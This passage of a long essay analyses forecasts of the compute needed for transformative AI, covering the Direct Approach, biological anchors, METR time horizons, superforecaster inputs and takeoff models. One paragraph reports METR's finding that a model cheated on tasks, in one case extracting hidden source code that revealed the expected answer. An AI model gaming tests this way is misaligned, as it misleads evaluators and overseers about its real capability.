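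DeepMind also fitted its equation to models trained on internet text, and science may be harder to learn. A commenter on Barnett's first post about the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, asked what would happen if developers had already used all the scientific papers they could find. Adding other text might keep reducing the overall loss without making the model better at science. Barnett suggested adding about two orders of magnitude to allow for the difference in data.

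These objections mostly suggest that the bound is too low for the method it describes. That matters less if developers use a method that needs less compute. Liu calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to produce a convincing paper would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute and cost 200 years of world GDP. He concluded that the first AGI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. Sempere summed up the Direct Approach as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on scaling laws continuing to hold.

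### From Barnett's bound to his estimate

In his first post, Barnett used a graph of the relationship between compute and *k* for several values of the slowdown. Readers could choose a value by judging how long a text DeepMind's model Chinchilla could write before it lost coherence. A reader who thought it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50, then follow the corresponding line up to the length of a scientific paper. Assuming the algorithms of 2022, this gave Barnett a central estimate between 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP and a hard upper bound of about 1e40. He thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI, but hoped it could be a better foundation than existing models.

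Later in 2023, Barnett gave his own distribution for the compute requirement, assuming 2023 algorithms. It was centred near 1e32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach's distribution peaked near 1e35 FLOP, and Barnett said he had lowered that estimate by a few orders of magnitude because it described an upper bound.

Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in its interactive model by multiplying every value's distance from 1e25 FLOP, on the logarithmic scale, by 5/7. This moves 1e35 to about 1e32 (25 + 10 × 5/7 = 32.1). Epoch reasoned that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement if similar models remained the dominant approach. The direction of this adjustment follows from the argument about imitation, but its size is a judgement. A factor of 3/7 would have given about 2e29. One critic of Barnett's forecast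 thought imitation so inefficient that about 1e29 was a reasonable peak.

Barnett's narrower spread is also largely a judgement. Multiplying a standard deviation of 8 OOM by 5/7 gives 5.7, almost twice his figure. Past runs had already made the lowest values unlikely, which justifies some narrowing, but only at the low end. The size of the spread matters for short-term forecasts. A normal distribution centred on 1e32 puts 16% of its probability below 1e29 if the standard deviation is 3 OOM, and 30% if it is 5.7.

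We have to convert Barnett's estimate of 1e32 to 2020 algorithms before comparing it with Cotra's. If algorithms improved threefold each year, three years of progress amount to 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), and his estimate becomes about 3e33. That is only one OOM below the median of Cotra's mixture when each hypothesis is treated as a single point.

The agreement is some evidence for both estimates, since text prediction and neurons are very different starting points. But it isn't strong evidence, because Barnett and Besiroglu knew Cotra's results when they chose their inputs, and small changes in those inputs would have moved the bound by several orders of magnitude. Barnett said that he hadn't adjusted the inputs to get a particular date, and that the result surprised him.

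### What METR's time horizon measures

The Direct Approach infers capability from loss. METR tests capability more directly by giving models tasks, mostly in software, and comparing their success with the time people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To calculate this, METR timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

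This differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns feedback during training, and from *k*, since a model can finish a long programming task in a way no human programmer would.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 could complete tasks that took a programmer about 4 minutes, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and METR can't find the limit of a model's ability without tasks that the model fails.

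Having few long tasks would produce intervals about this wide. If a collection has only ten tasks that take people around 12 hours, and a model completes five, the model's true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Uncertainty about one model's time horizon can change the apparent trend. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 12 hours, horizons doubled about every 102 days from o1 to Opus 4.6. The doubling time is 147 days if the true value is 5 hours, and 64 days if it is 66 hours. A trend line through many models is more stable than this comparison between two, but the latest models still strongly affect its slope.

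### Choosing where the trend begins

METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported the faster estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks. Its January table gives doubling times of about 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which correspond to growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 a year.

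The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. For the period since 2023, METR's old task collection gave 165 days and its new one gave 131, although the two sets of models were mostly the same. Poleg reports a later fit to 26 models, up to April 2026, with doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023. The additional data left both figures nearly unchanged, so the doubling time since 2023 is still shorter than the overall one.

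Which period to use depends on why progress sped up. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox sees two trends, with doubling times of about 7 and 3.5 months, and mentions reasoning models as a possible explanation for the change in 2024. The recent data are the best guide if these models permanently changed the rate of progress, but the longer trend may be better if they gave a temporary boost. Forecasters who choose the period since 2024 because it looks fastest are also selecting their evidence, and should allow for that.

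### How long a horizon is enough?

Forecasting from the trend requires choosing the horizon at which AI could fully automate a job. In 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required for an automated coder, a system that could take over all of an AI company's programming, from three years to one. Both figures are judgements, because no one has yet measured the horizon at which this becomes possible.

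The next table extends the three trends from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to one and three years of human work, at 2,000 hours a year. The last column assumes physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year.

| Trend since | Horizon of one year | Horizon of three years | Growth in effective compute before a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Early 2030 | Late 2030 | 4.7 OOM |
| 2023 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 | 3.1 OOM |
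| 2024 | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 | 2.1 OOM |

Kokotajlo's change brings the date forward by five to ten months, depending on the trend, while the choice of trend shifts it by about two years or more. Tripling the required horizon adds only 1.6 doublings, so even large disagreements about the requirement have a modest effect on the date if growth remains exponential. They would matter much more if growth slowed.

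An automated coder isn't necessarily TAI, and METR's tasks are easier to specify and check than much of the work in the economy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

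Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by AI companies, that the problem is larger. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Four months of data from one company is too little to replace METR's trend, but it measures something closer to economic usefulness, so a forecaster should at least widen the error bars on any estimate that relies on METR's tasks alone.

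Models can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts, and running more tests can't settle whether a forbidden solution should count as a failure.

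### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Scaling laws like DeepMind's describe only pretraining. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Training a model this way to choose a research direction is harder, since success may be ill-defined or slow to confirm.

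Reinforcement learning weakens the connection between loss and capability. A reasoning model may write pages of working that no scientist would write, so a judge could identify it immediately even though it solves more problems than a model that imitates people. Its *k* would therefore fall as it became more useful. The Direct Approach could still give a valid upper bound on the compute needed, but the true requirement might be much further below it.

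Scaling up reinforcement learning can also make capability grow faster than total training compute for a while. Suppose a developer spends 1e26 FLOP on pretraining and 1e24 on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold only doubles the total, from about 1e26 to 2e26. Another tenfold increase would bring the total to 1.1e27, more than five times the previous total. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If so, the last column of the previous table understates the compute needed, at least for the faster trends.

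A developer can also get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. The extra compute doesn't count towards the training requirement, *R*, although it may determine whether the model is good enough. *R* therefore has no single value, because a model trained with less compute might do the same work as one trained with more if it uses more compute each time it runs.

The compute needed to run many copies limits this trade. If each of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips performs 1e15 FLOP/s, they could run 20 million copies of a system that needs as much compute as Cotra's estimate for the human brain. If each copy needed 100 times more compute because it had to think for longer, the chips could run only 200,000. That might be enough to speed up AI research, but it would be a very small workforce to increase world economic growth tenfold.

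A forecaster who infers *R* from recent capability gains has to estimate how much of the improvement came from each of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer thinking. Without those figures, the estimate of *R* needs a wider margin of error.

### Adding a study to the prior

The invented example from earlier shows how such evidence can change a forecast. The prior is centred on 1e33 FLOP with a standard deviation of 4 OOM, and a study estimates 1e31 FLOP. The forecaster combines the two with the weighting rule, then excludes everything below 1.2e29 FLOP, the earlier cut-off based on Grok 4. The last column gives the chance that the requirement falls within the next three OOM, between 1.2e29 and 1.2e32 FLOP.

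| Evidence | Distribution before the exclusion (log FLOP) | Probability excluded | Chance that the next three OOM suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No study | 33 ± 4 | 16% | 29% |
| Study with an error of 8 OOM | 32.6 ± 3.6 | 16% | 33% |
| Study with an error of 3 OOM and a proxy mismatch of 4 | 32.2 ± 3.1 | 16% | 39% |
| Study with an error of 3 OOM | 31.7 ± 2.4 | 14% | 49% |

All three versions of the study give the same estimate, so the difference between 33% and 49% comes entirely from how accurate the forecaster thinks the study is. The version considered most accurate puts the centre of the distribution closest to the cut-off, but it also makes the distribution narrower, which leaves slightly less probability to exclude. Most of the probability it adds to the next three orders of magnitude comes from values above that range.

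The Direct Approach has an error of about 8 OOM before allowing for differences between internet text and science, so it belongs near the second row. Its estimate is also higher than the invented study's. If we take its estimate as 1e32 with 2023 algorithms, convert it to 3e33 and use an error of 8 OOM, the chance for the next three OOM is 30%, almost the same as with no study.

Using Barnett's standard deviation of 3 OOM as the study's error gives 28%. A more accurate study lowers the chance slightly because it makes values far below its estimate less likely, and the range in question is below that estimate. But Barnett's distribution already includes his judgement about how far the requirement lies below the bound, so treating it as a raw measurement risks double counting.

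An estimate based on METR's trend needs a different error distribution. A forecaster who starts from a current model and adds the compute needed to reach a longer time horizon has already assumed that the current model's compute isn't enough. A normal error would put some probability below that amount, and excluding it afterwards would count the same evidence twice. It would be better to put the uncertainty on the orders of magnitude of compute still needed, which can't be negative, with a long upper tail in case progress on judgement-heavy work remains slow.

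## Checking the estimates

Nobody can yet compare these estimates with the true compute requirement, but forecasters can check parts of them. They can vary a model's inputs, run it from an earlier date, look at what else it predicts, and compare its assumptions with outside forecasts and later events. Most of these checks test assumptions about how fast effective compute grows, and very few test assumptions about how much compute TAI needs.

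### Which inputs matter

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how far the output moves. It shows which inputs matter, but not whether their values are right. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's detailed model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford even the compute to rerun evolution. Nostalgebraist added that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress deserved even less trust because it was based on so little research.

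In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thinks the complaint about Moore's law was wrong, because a forecast can depend on a background assumption and still be informative. Every forecast assumes, for example, that no meteor hits the Earth. But he accepts the broader point that the output of a complicated model can depend mainly on one or two inputs, in this case algorithmic progress.

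Cotra had published a spreadsheet so readers could try their own inputs. Alexander did so in an earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022). He put more weight on the lifetime hypothesis and less on the genome, and he lowered the assumed maximum spending on a training run from 1% of GDP to 0.1% and economic growth from 3% to 2%. He also assumed the price of compute would halve every 3.5 years instead of 2.5, and that algorithms would halve the compute needed every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes didn't really do much.

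One reason is that they pushed in different directions. Over 30 years, the slower fall in prices removes about one OOM of compute, and the lower spending limit can remove another. Faster algorithmic progress offsets some of this. Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress can also hide the effect of a faster rate. Under her medium-horizon hypothesis, algorithms could improve by at most three OOM, a limit they reach in 15 years at Alexander's rate. After that, a faster rate makes no difference unless the user also raises the limit.

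In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) called Cotra's model overconfident because it uses fixed inputs. To see why, consider an invented example in which developers in 2020 were 11 orders of magnitude short of the compute needed for transformative AI, give or take 4, and the growth rate of effective compute is uncertain.

| Growth in effective compute | Chance that TAI is feasible by 2030 | By 2050 |
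|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOM a year | 1% | 11% |
| 0.4 OOM a year | 4% | 60% |
| 1 OOM a year | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Equal chance of each rate | 15% | 57% |

A forecaster who fixes the rate at 0.4 gets almost the same probability for 2050 as one who is unsure of it, but only about a quarter of the probability for 2030. Looking at the median alone would miss this difference. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecasts of 2026. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett also thinks that allowing for uncertainty in the inputs would make her distribution much wider, and he doubts that the model should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much.

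Hobbhahn also tried shortening the halving time for algorithms to between 1.3 and 1.6 years and cutting the weights on the evolution and genome hypotheses from 10% each to 3% and 1%. He assumed that a transformative model would need about a third of the brain's computing speed, while Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's speed. With these changes, the median fell to 2036. This doesn't show the effect of faster algorithms alone, because the change in computing speed lowers the medians of Cotra's three horizon hypotheses by about 2.7 OOM.

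He made one change that pushed the date later, which was to assume slower hardware progress. In December 2023, he wrote that he had probably been wrong about this and that his median was now 2030 or earlier.

### Running the method from earlier years

A hindcast shows what a method would have predicted from the information available at an earlier date. In Yudkowsky's critique of Cotra, written as a dialogue, a fictional character representing Open Philanthropy defends Cotra's method by claiming that it would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. *Biological Anchors* quotes this claim, but the quoted passage gives no results to support it.

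If the claim is true, it helps answer the charge that Cotra's date follows Platt's Law. Someone who always puts AI thirty years away would have said 2030 in 2000 and 2040 in 2010, not 2050 both times. But it does little to show that 2050 is right. In the simplest version of the model, with everything in logarithms, the date is

*year* + (*requirement* − *effective compute that year*)/*growth per year*.

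If effective compute grows at exactly the assumed rate, the forecast date stays the same, whatever the compute requirement. A requirement of 1e45 FLOP would give a later but equally stable date. A stable hindcast therefore supports the assumed growth rate but does not test the requirement.

Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast is a better test because he made it before the outcome was known. He predicted the computing power that would be available in 2010, and computers reached that level in 2008. His figure for the brain was a hundredth of Cotra's, which would account for an error of only a few years. Human-level AI still didn't arrive, and Alexander suggests that this was because Moravec had ignored the extra compute needed for training. A forecaster can thus be roughly right about hardware and the brain but wrong about how to use those estimates to predict AI. In Cotra's model, that step still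 depends mostly on judgement.

Yudkowsky proposed checking estimates of algorithmic progress against the past. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two or three years, researchers using 2006 techniques should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with about 50 times its compute. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

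Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, answered with data from chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. This means the compute needed halved every three and a half years over roughly 20 years, which is the slowest rate Cotra used. But 1990s programs basically can't reach the 2015 standard by using more compute.

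A multiplier for algorithmic progress therefore works well for performance that older methods could reach, but can fail completely beyond that. This is a problem for any requirement defined with 2020 algorithms. If no amount of compute would have been enough with those algorithms, the requirement has no finite value, even if a later method needs little compute.

Barnett tested Platt's Law by fitting a line to past forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts. The full set didn't fit the law well. After he dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he called super arbitrary, the fit looked passable and the median forecast was 25 years away, compared with 32 for Cotra's. A result that depends so much on which forecasts are included is weak evidence for or against her forecast.

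### Bees, mice and language models

If a model needs ten times as much computation as a human brain to match it, as in Cotra's comparison, roughly the same should be true of a model that matches a mouse. GPT-3 had about 1e11 parameters and performed about 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, so it should match a brain with a tenth of the computing speed of a mouse's. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain. The models of 2020 should therefore have been somewhat more capable than bees and less capable than mice.

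Cotra thought AlphaStar and the honeybee seemed about equally impressive, and Alexander asked what they were supposed to be impressive at. A good test would need tasks that animals and models can both attempt. GPT-3 could write a paragraph and a mouse can find its way around an unfamiliar room, but neither could do the other's task. With so little overlap, almost any result would have been compatible with the prediction.

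Later models provide a harder test. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with 1e27 FLOP, divided between parameters and data in the proportions DeepMind recommended, the model would have about 3e12 parameters and perform about 2.6e13 FLOP per subjective second. On Cotra's scale, it should be about as capable as an animal whose brain computes two or three times as fast as a mouse's.

On Cotra's scale, Astra would be far below a human even if it were ten times larger than this calculation suggests. That seems badly wrong for some kinds of work, since an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

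The result favours a lower compute requirement, but it is hard to say how much lower. If a model of this speed could do all the work required of TAI, Cotra's figure for the speed would be nearly 400 times too high. Correcting it would lower the medians of the horizon hypotheses by more than 4.5 OOM. But so far, models do much worse on work that requires judgement than on programming. They also write long chains of reasoning, so they use more computation on a problem than their speed per word suggests.

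### What outside forecasters expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides independent forecasts to compare with Cotra's growth assumptions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the median answer of 31 or 32 superforecasters to each question.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 |
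| Halving time for the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time for that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time for compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Their most aggressive inputs give about 2065, and their most conservative give a date after 2100. The largest part of the difference comes from how fast spending grows.

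Hadshar and the institute repeated the exercise with the Direct Approach. Epoch AI's default inputs gave a median of 2036, the superforecasters' gave 2065, and the tournament experts' gave 2052. Spending growth was again the main reason the dates differed. Epoch AI expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11%. The superforecasters' inputs give dates 25 years apart in the two models, so the dates depend heavily on parts of the models that the superforecasters never forecast.

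Cotra's forecasts of hardware and spending have been closer than the superforecasters'. By 2023, a dollar already bought more computation than either she or the superforecasters had predicted for 2024 or 2025. Epoch AI put the largest reasonable training run of 2023 at $60 million, well above the superforecasters' median for 2024.

The gap has since widened. The superforecasters' median starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. If the reported cost of $500 million to $1 billion for Astra is right, OpenAI passed that 2050 figure in 2026. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 looks about a year early. Measured from Epoch AI's figure for 2023, spending has doubled every nine to twelve months, much faster than in either forecast. But both forecasts cover decades, and growth could still slow enough to bring the long-run average closer to the forecast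 rates.

The superforecasters were closer on algorithmic progress. Part of the difference on hardware arises because they were asked to forecast retail prices, whereas Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large companies get. The tournament also closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The superforecasters' inputs give Cotra's model about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but they put the chance at 3.75% when asked directly, so none of these dates represents what they believed. They also gave a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Both exercises reused the models' own compute requirements, so they don't support the anchors or Epoch AI's bound. A much lower requirement would give early dates even with the superforecasters' inputs.

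### Scoring the growth rates

In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, AI speeds up its own development. As AI does more of the work of AI research, algorithms and hardware improve faster, and the next systems can do even more of it. Davidson measured progress by the share of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, that AI could profitably perform. In his central case, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

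In 2025, John Crox compared the takeoff model's growth rates with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Alexander drew on this comparison for his review, but his figures differ from Crox's.

| | Expected growth in effective compute per year | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crox's update | 2.5x (0.40 OOM) | about 12x (1.08 OOM) |
| Alexander's review | 3.6x (0.56 OOM) | 10.7x (1.03 OOM) |

The later estimates are nearly the same. Both assume that algorithms improve threefold each year. Crox multiplied this by 4x to 5x annual growth in physical compute, and Alexander by 3.6x. The difference probably comes from different ways of measuring physical compute. Epoch AI's direct count gave growth of about 4.6x a year, while multiplying its separate estimates for spending (2.6x) and hardware (1.35x) gives 3.5x.

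The expected rates are harder to reconcile. Davidson's settings do imply about 2.5x a year, with physical compute roughly doubling and algorithms improving by about a quarter. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply a similar rate, 2.3x to 2.6x for most of her hypotheses. Alexander's 3.6x may be a slip, since he gives the same number for actual growth in physical compute. The figure could also describe Cotra's assumptions for the years before 2025, when she expected spending to rise from about $20 million to $1 billion. That growth in spending, combined with her rates for prices and algorithms, gives about 3.7x. For the long run, 2.5x is the better figure for both forecasters.

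Algorithmic progress accounts for a little over half of the error in Crox's comparison and about three quarters in Alexander's. Physical compute accounts for the rest. So if the threefold figure for algorithmic progress is correct, Cotra's largest single mistake was underestimating that progress.

But the threefold rate of algorithmic progress is an estimate from a small and disputed literature. If the rate were 1.3x a year, near the bottom of the plausible range, effective compute would have grown by only 4.7x a year, not far above what Cotra expected before 2025. Outsiders can estimate physical compute from chips, running times and published models, but nobody observes effective compute, so this comparison tests one uncertain estimate against another.

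### How the dates changed

The forecast date depends on the growth rate, even when the compute requirement stays the same. If effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year, a median date of 2050 means that developers were 12 OOM short of the requirement in 2020. At Crox's higher rate, they covered 5.4 of those 12 OOM by 2025. A forecaster who expects growth to return to 0.4 OOM a year would then predict 2041, and one who expects the faster growth to continue would predict 2031.

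Alexander writes that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030, but Crox also changed the requirement.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then considered several scenarios, with full automation arriving between 2026 and 2035, and gave 2030 as his overall estimate. Faster growth alone accounts for a little over half of the shift from 2040 to 2030.

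He lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms as the baseline. To get this number, he estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. By Davidson's figures, full automation would take a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute. The 2.5% is a judgement, informed by tests in which the models did about as well as researchers working for a few hours. Changing it to 1% or 10% moves the requirement by less than one order of magnitude.

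The remaining distance matters much more. Davidson's estimate of six OOM between 1% and 100% rests on seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size. If the distance were 12 OOM, the same starting point would give a requirement of about 6e37. So Crox replaced one uncertain requirement with another that is closer to present systems but still depends on a long extrapolation.

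In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that in 2020 she gave TAI about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She then moved the median to 2040. She attributed this more to further thought and conversation than to events, so the revision is weak evidence of how well the original model had performed.

Her later forecasts concern narrower questions that can be settled sooner. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. This is evidence that AI coding ability has grown faster than she expected, but it doesn't directly test a model of economic transformation.

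The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, dropped biological anchors altogether. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasters read and discuss one another's work, so their shared move towards earlier dates is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

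### Were the anchors right by luck?

Alexander argues that Cotra's anchors fit well with AI's progress since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. He notes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle. He says this might mean that averaging worked as intended, or it might have been "just good luck".

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to Alexander's review, rejects the argument that the extremes cancel out. It gives the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but includes small chances that the Second Coming ends all work and that aliens arrive with advanced technology. These two absurd possibilities might cancel out, but a prime minister reading the forecast would have good reason to distrust the rest of it.

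The reply also explains when rough estimates work. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. Averaging several methods also helps if each gives a noisy estimate of the same quantity, but not if the person has no reliable way of producing any of the estimates.

This is a fair criticism of the cancelling argument, but the comparison to the economist is harsh. Cotra included evolution because rerunning it would be one way to produce intelligence, however wasteful, and she gave it only 10% of the weight. The reply's case against the middle anchors is stronger, since they depend on guesses about the model's speed and horizon that could each be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

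In a comment on the reply, one reader suspects that a large institution will tend to get a long report whose conclusion doesn't shock it. The direction of Cotra's adjustment for algorithmic progress is consistent with this suspicion, but also with an honest attempt to correct for easy benchmarks, so we can't tell which it was from the outcome alone.

The reply's claim that Yudkowsky won because he expected AI sooner is premature, since TAI hasn't arrived and he gave no full distribution to score. Alexander's praise for the anchors has a similar problem. They look accurate because correcting the growth rates gives a date near 2030, which many forecasters now expect, but some of those forecasts come from updated versions of the same framework.

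Even if transformative AI arrived in 2030, it would be hard to tell how accurate the anchors were. The next table shows the case where physical compute grows 3.6x a year from Astra's estimated 1e27 FLOP and the largest training run of 2030 is transformative. It converts that run's compute to the equivalent amount with 2020 algorithms and compares the result with 3e34 FLOP, the centre of Cotra's hypotheses.

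| Algorithmic progress per year | The 2030 run in 2020 units | Compared with Cotra's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2e30 | 4 OOM lower |
| 3x | 1e34 | half an OOM lower |
| 6x | 1e37 | 2.5 OOM higher |

Cotra's estimate would look excellent with 3x progress and far too high with 1.3x. The run would show only that the requirement was somewhere between the largest failed run and 1e37 if progress were 6x.

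Suppose, though, that everyone agreed on the conversion and the requirement turned out to be within 1.5 OOM of Cotra's central estimate. A sound method with a standard deviation of 2 OOM would come that close about 55% of the time, and a number picked at random from a 20-OOM range would do so about 15% of the time. Someone who began with even odds between skill and luck should then put the chance of luck at about 22%.
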